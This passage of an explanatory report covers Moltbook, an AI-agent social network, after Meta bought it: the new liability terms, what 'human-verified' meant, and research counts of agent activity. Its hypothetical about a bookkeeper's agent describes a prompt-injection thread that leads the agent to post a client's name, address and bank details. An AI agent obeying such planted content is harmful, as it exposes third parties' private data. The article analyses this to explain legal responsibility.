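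The cancelled keys and the human check are less certain than the new terms. Claw Times reports both, but it may have relied on the same post. It also wrongly suggests that the database leak overlapped with the sale. Wiz found the leak, and Moltbook fixed it, more than five weeks before the sale. The summaries of the Business Insider and Verge stories don't mention cancelled keys or a human check.

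If Moltbook had cut off every agent at once, posting should have collapsed until owners reconnected them. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, whose software checked for new posts every two minutes, puts daily volume after the February peak at roughly 12,000 to 35,000 posts and reports no collapse. But the researchers were looking for a break on 10 March, so they may not have mentioned a short dip a week later. Moltbook could also have given owners time before the old keys stopped working. Some kind of reset probably happened, but it may have been less sudden than Prakash's post implies.

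Neither source explains what the human check involved. It may have been little more than a repeat of the original claim step, because Shapiro and Digital Today both report that people still needed an X account to sign up. Meta hadn't linked Moltbook to Facebook or Instagram accounts.

### Who answers for an agent

Before the sale, Moltbook had five short rules. Shapiro reports that under these rules, agents were responsible for their posts, and owners were expected to monitor and manage their agents.

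The new terms say, in bold capitals, that agents have no "legal eligibility" on the site and that users are "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". Users are responsible even if the agent acted on its own or nobody intended the result. An omission could be, for example, an agent not deleting a post after its owner told it to.

The old rule suited a site that presented itself as belonging to the agents, but it had little practical effect. Moltbook could ban an agent, but nobody could make the agent pay compensation. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* states that AI agents aren't legal persons anywhere and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. If so, the new clause mostly stated what a court would probably have assumed anyway.

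### A client's bank details

Suppose Tom is a self-employed bookkeeper whose OpenClaw agent can read his client files. The agent visits Moltbook, finds a request for examples of confusing invoices, and posts one. The invoice shows the name, home address and bank details of Tom's client Ruth, who has never heard of Moltbook.

Under the old rules, the agent was responsible for the post, and Tom's job was to monitor the agent. If he checked its posts every morning and deleted this one as soon as he saw it, he could fairly say he had followed the rules. Under the new terms, Tom is responsible from the moment the post appears, even though he was asleep and the thread was a prompt injection meant to get agents to reveal such files.

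The clause lets Moltbook suspend Tom's account without showing that he was careless. If Ruth drops him as her bookkeeper and he tries to recover the lost income from Moltbook, the company can reply that he agreed to bear this risk.

The clause might also help Moltbook if Ruth won damages from the company and it tried to recover the money from Tom. Companies usually rely on an indemnity for this, which is a separate promise by the user to cover the company's losses. The published accounts of Moltbook's terms don't mention one.

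Ruth never accepted the terms, and a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so the word "solely" can't stop her from making a claim against Moltbook or Meta as well as Tom. In the United States, a federal law known as Section 230 protects websites from most claims over what their users post. Ruth's lawyer could argue that Moltbook did more than host the post, because it uses a checklist to send agents to the site and encourage them to take part. It's hard to predict whether a court would accept that.

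Regulators aren't bound by the terms either. EDRM's *Moltbook and the Rise of AI Agent Networks* (2026) argues that an agent that reveals client data on Moltbook could cause a breach of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, whether a person or a machine initiated the disclosure. The law firm AMLEGALS adds that an owner whose agent falls for a malicious post would probably fail the requirement for reasonable security. A regulator could therefore act against Tom even if Moltbook didn't.

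AMLEGALS calls the owner the "principal", the legal term for someone who authorises another person to act for them. The comparison is loose because courts developed those rules for human agents, but a bookkeeper who gives software access to his clients' files will find it hard to blame the software. EDRM is less sure that responsibility is always easy to trace, especially when one agent's post triggers another agent's mistake. Whoever planted the injection may deserve most of the blame for Ruth's leak, and the clause doesn't protect that person from Ruth or Tom.

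Moltbook may struggle to enforce the clause against some users. It accepts 13-year-olds, and in many countries it is difficult to hold a child to a contract. Courts can also refuse to apply terms that treat consumers unfairly, and might do so if a thief had used an API key that Moltbook had leaked to post Ruth's invoice.

Somebody also has to find the user. In August, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) checked the X accounts linked to 1,494 of Moltbook's more persistent agents. Of these accounts, 213, or one in seven, no longer existed under that name, because X had suspended them or the owners had renamed or deleted them. Moltbook may have email addresses for some of these owners, but a victim like Ruth would see only a dead link.

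### What "human-verified" meant

In the spring, Moltbook's homepage showed separate totals for registered and "human-verified" agents. On 6 June, it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7%) were listed as human-verified.

The smaller number is probably not a count of agents that had passed a new check in March. Moltbook already claimed 202,743 verified agents on its homepage on 7 April, three weeks after the reset. Only about 177,000 agents had ever posted or commented by mid-April, and most of them had stopped. Their owners probably would not have rushed back to verify agents they no longer used.

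"Human-verified" probably meant that somebody had claimed the agent on X, usually before the sale. This fits Lai and colleagues' data, in which 97% of agents had an owner's X handle. The label therefore has the same weaknesses as the original claim step.

Growth was slow by then. The number of verified agents rose by about 100 a day between 7 and 29 April, reaching 204,940, and then by about 50 a day until 6 June. Total registrations grew by about 205 a day in that second period, so roughly one new agent in four was getting verified, compared with 7% of all agents since the launch. This suggests that scripts were creating far fewer empty accounts. Moltbook doesn't seem to have removed the old empty accounts, because total registrations were higher in June than before the sale.

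### Activity after the sale

Researchers' counts of agents that had ever posted or commented are much more informative:

| Data up to | Agents that had ever posted or commented | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 120,852 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 29 March | 175,036 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| 14 April | 176,854 | *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* |
| 15 June | 181,585 | Lai and colleagues |
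| 31 July | 183,565 | Di Ciocco and colleagues |
| 6 October | 184,909 | De Marzo and colleagues |

The jump in March probably reflects more complete data rather than a rush of new agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports nearly 124,000 active agents in a single week around the launch, more than Zerhoudi and colleagues counted in six weeks. So the share of registered agents that had ever been active by the time of the sale was probably closer to 6% than to the 4% implied by the six-week count.

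Fewer than 10,000 agents became active for the first time between the end of March and early October. By early October, De Marzo and colleagues saw a few tens of newcomers a day. The number of weekly active agents had fallen to fewer than about 12,000, less than a tenth of its peak.

Posting fell more gradually. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* reports a median of 20,421 posts a day for March and April, after a peak of 371,085 on 9 February, and found no break in volume on the day Meta confirmed the purchase. Moltbook's counter showed 3,297,702 posts and 17,899,812 comments on 7 June, according to Lai and colleagues. The totals had risen by an average of about 15,900 posts and 60,000 comments a day since 3 March.

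De Marzo and colleagues found about 10,000 posts a day in early October. Their software had been missing around 15% of new posts since June, so the true figure may have been closer to 12,000. Either way, agents were posting much less than in the spring.

Di Ciocco and colleagues found that weekly posts kept falling through July while comments stayed fairly steady. One possible reason is the checklist Moltbook introduced just before the sale, which put replies ahead of new posts.

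Most agents had never stayed long, so none of this suggests that Meta drove them away. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* reports that 28.5% of the agents that posted did so only once. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that tens of thousands of agents made their first and last posts less than two weeks apart, while only hundreds made them three months or more apart.

Agents also seem to have kept responding to posts in the same way. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and found that commenting slowed at a similar pace in every month's sample. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. If Meta had substantially changed how Moltbook selected posts for its feed, this pattern would probably have shifted.

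### What the totals include

The post and comment totals exaggerate how much discussion there was. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments, often leaving suspicious totals such as 505 or 1,005 on a post. These were 0.8% of all posts but had about ten million comments, roughly half of those the researchers had stored.

Estimates of how many posts were token minting vary widely. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) set aside 449,161 of the 2,126,738 posts made by 16 March, or 21%, as mostly automated minting traffic. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* classed only 815,779 of 2.19 million posts, or 37%, as discussion. The first study removed whole boards but kept m/general, where much of the minting took place, so it probably missed many minting posts.

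The number of boards on Moltbook is misleading because most were probably empty. De Marzo and colleagues counted 33,324 boards by October, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found posts in only 7,240 by the end of July.

### The agents that stayed

To separate regular participants from agents that someone had tried once and forgotten, Lai and colleagues kept agents whose accounts were at least 15 days old and that had posted or commented at least ten times, with no more than one gap longer than a week. Only 30,076 of the 181,585 agents (17%) qualified.

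The researchers then measured how much these agents' posts and comments varied in meaning. Week by week, individual agents became more repetitive, and different agents became slightly more alike. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that whole boards also grew more alike towards the end of July, and that their content drifted further from the topics in their names.

Some agents kept producing varied material. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners in July and August and surveyed 53. Owners of the more varied agents cared more about avoiding repetition, gave their agents a wider range of material, and changed it when the posts became stale. How often they stepped in didn't distinguish them from other owners. The owners who took part were probably keener than most, so the findings don't describe a typical owner, but they show that some people were still putting effort into their agents months after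 the sale.

### Still online

Moltbook was still online and owned by Meta at the end of November. The latest detailed activity figures, from De Marzo and colleagues in early October, cover only agents. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the people who visit to read.

Meta said in March that existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily, but it doesn't appear to have set a closing date or announced any plans for the site. Keeping it running presumably costs Meta little, while closing it would renew questions about why Meta bought it.

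Meta also left Moltbook's data open to outsiders for at least six months. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* warned in the spring that a rule change could end researchers' access, but De Marzo and colleagues were still downloading posts through the public API in October.
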